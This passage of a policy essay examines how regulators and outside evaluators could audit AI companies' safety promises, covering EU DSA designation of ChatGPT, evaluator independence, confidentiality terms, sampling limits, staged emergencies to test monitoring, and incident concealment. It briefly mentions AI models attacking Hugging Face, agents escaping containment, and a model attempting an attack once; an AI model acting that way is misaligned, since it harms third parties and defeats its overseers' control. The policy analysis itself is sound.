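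The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission classified the chatbot as a very large search engine because it searches the web as well as answering questions. Like the platforms, OpenAI will choose and pay its own auditor, and the first audit may not become public until early 2028.

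The DSA could still support the promise in the table, because it covers risks to users' mental health. If the Commission opened a case over ChatGPT, OpenAI could offer to meet a numerical target for harmful replies, and the Commission could make that offer binding, as it did with TikTok's promise to withdraw its rewards programme. None of the four laws sets such a target.

### Where the comparison with platforms weakens

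ProPublica could test Facebook's advertising because anyone could buy an advertisement, but outsiders have no such access to an AI model that only a company's staff use. Such models can already cause harm. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of one model had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests missed, and that it paused access to the model. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies write those assessments themselves. An outside examiner would need to work inside the company before a model is released.

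There are also few people qualified to do that work, and the EU code excuses companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Transluce, one of the four groups that OpenAI chose as assessors in November, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the Forum's members share funders and staff, and that several have close ties to the industry. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. These links don't show that any finding was biased, but picking examiners at random, as in Gujarat, achieves less if most depend on the same few funders.

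Governments would also have to build their own expertise, which takes more than hiring. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to LawAI (2026).

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI companies than it was for the platforms. Some details are dangerous to publish, such as how to make a model help with a cyberattack. But a company can also cite that danger to hide embarrassing results. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the account METR published.

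The terms of OpenAI's newer pilot are somewhat better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

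Sampling also can't measure the worst risks. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, an examiner would need about 3 million random trials without a failure, and even those would be weak evidence about an attack that a model might attempt only once. A commitment can instead set standards for the safeguards, which an examiner can test. OpenAI's new monitoring rules, for example, set time limits for alerting staff to worrying behaviour and pausing the activity. If an examiner staged 60 emergencies without warning and staff stopped them all in time, the examiner could say with 95% confidence that staff would miss fewer than about 5% of similar emergencies. But this result would cover only the kinds of emergency that the examiner thought to stage.

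AI products also change faster than an annual audit can follow. A company may test a chatbot in January and replace its model in March, so the January result no longer describes what people are using. The promise in the table therefore requires a new test before each major change. "Major" would need a clear definition, or the company could avoid testing by calling every update minor.

### Would companies stop making promises?

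A company that can lose money by breaking a specific promise has a reason to make a vague one, or none. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. According to Just Security's article, Anthropic's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

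No outsider could have enforced Anthropic's promise, so fear of punishment can't easily explain why the company dropped it. Its chief scientist blamed competition, which suggests that the same minimum duties should apply to every leading developer. Regulators can also ask for a specific commitment when a company needs something from them, as California and Delaware did when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Losing promises that were too vague to test would matter little.

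A more serious danger is that companies will hide incidents. After OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Other companies could reasonably conclude that disclosing less is safer.

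There is little direct evidence on whether they have done so. OpenAI's case is a poor test because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The risk is greatest for incidents that happen entirely inside a company, because no outside victim will reveal them.

US aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could similarly reduce the penalty when a company quickly reports a failure and fixes it, and punish concealment much more heavily. They would have to make reporting compulsory and define reportable incidents broadly enough to include an attack that injures nobody.

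Regulators also need a way to discover what a company conceals, and employees are often the only witnesses. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had hidden a failed test might not qualify.
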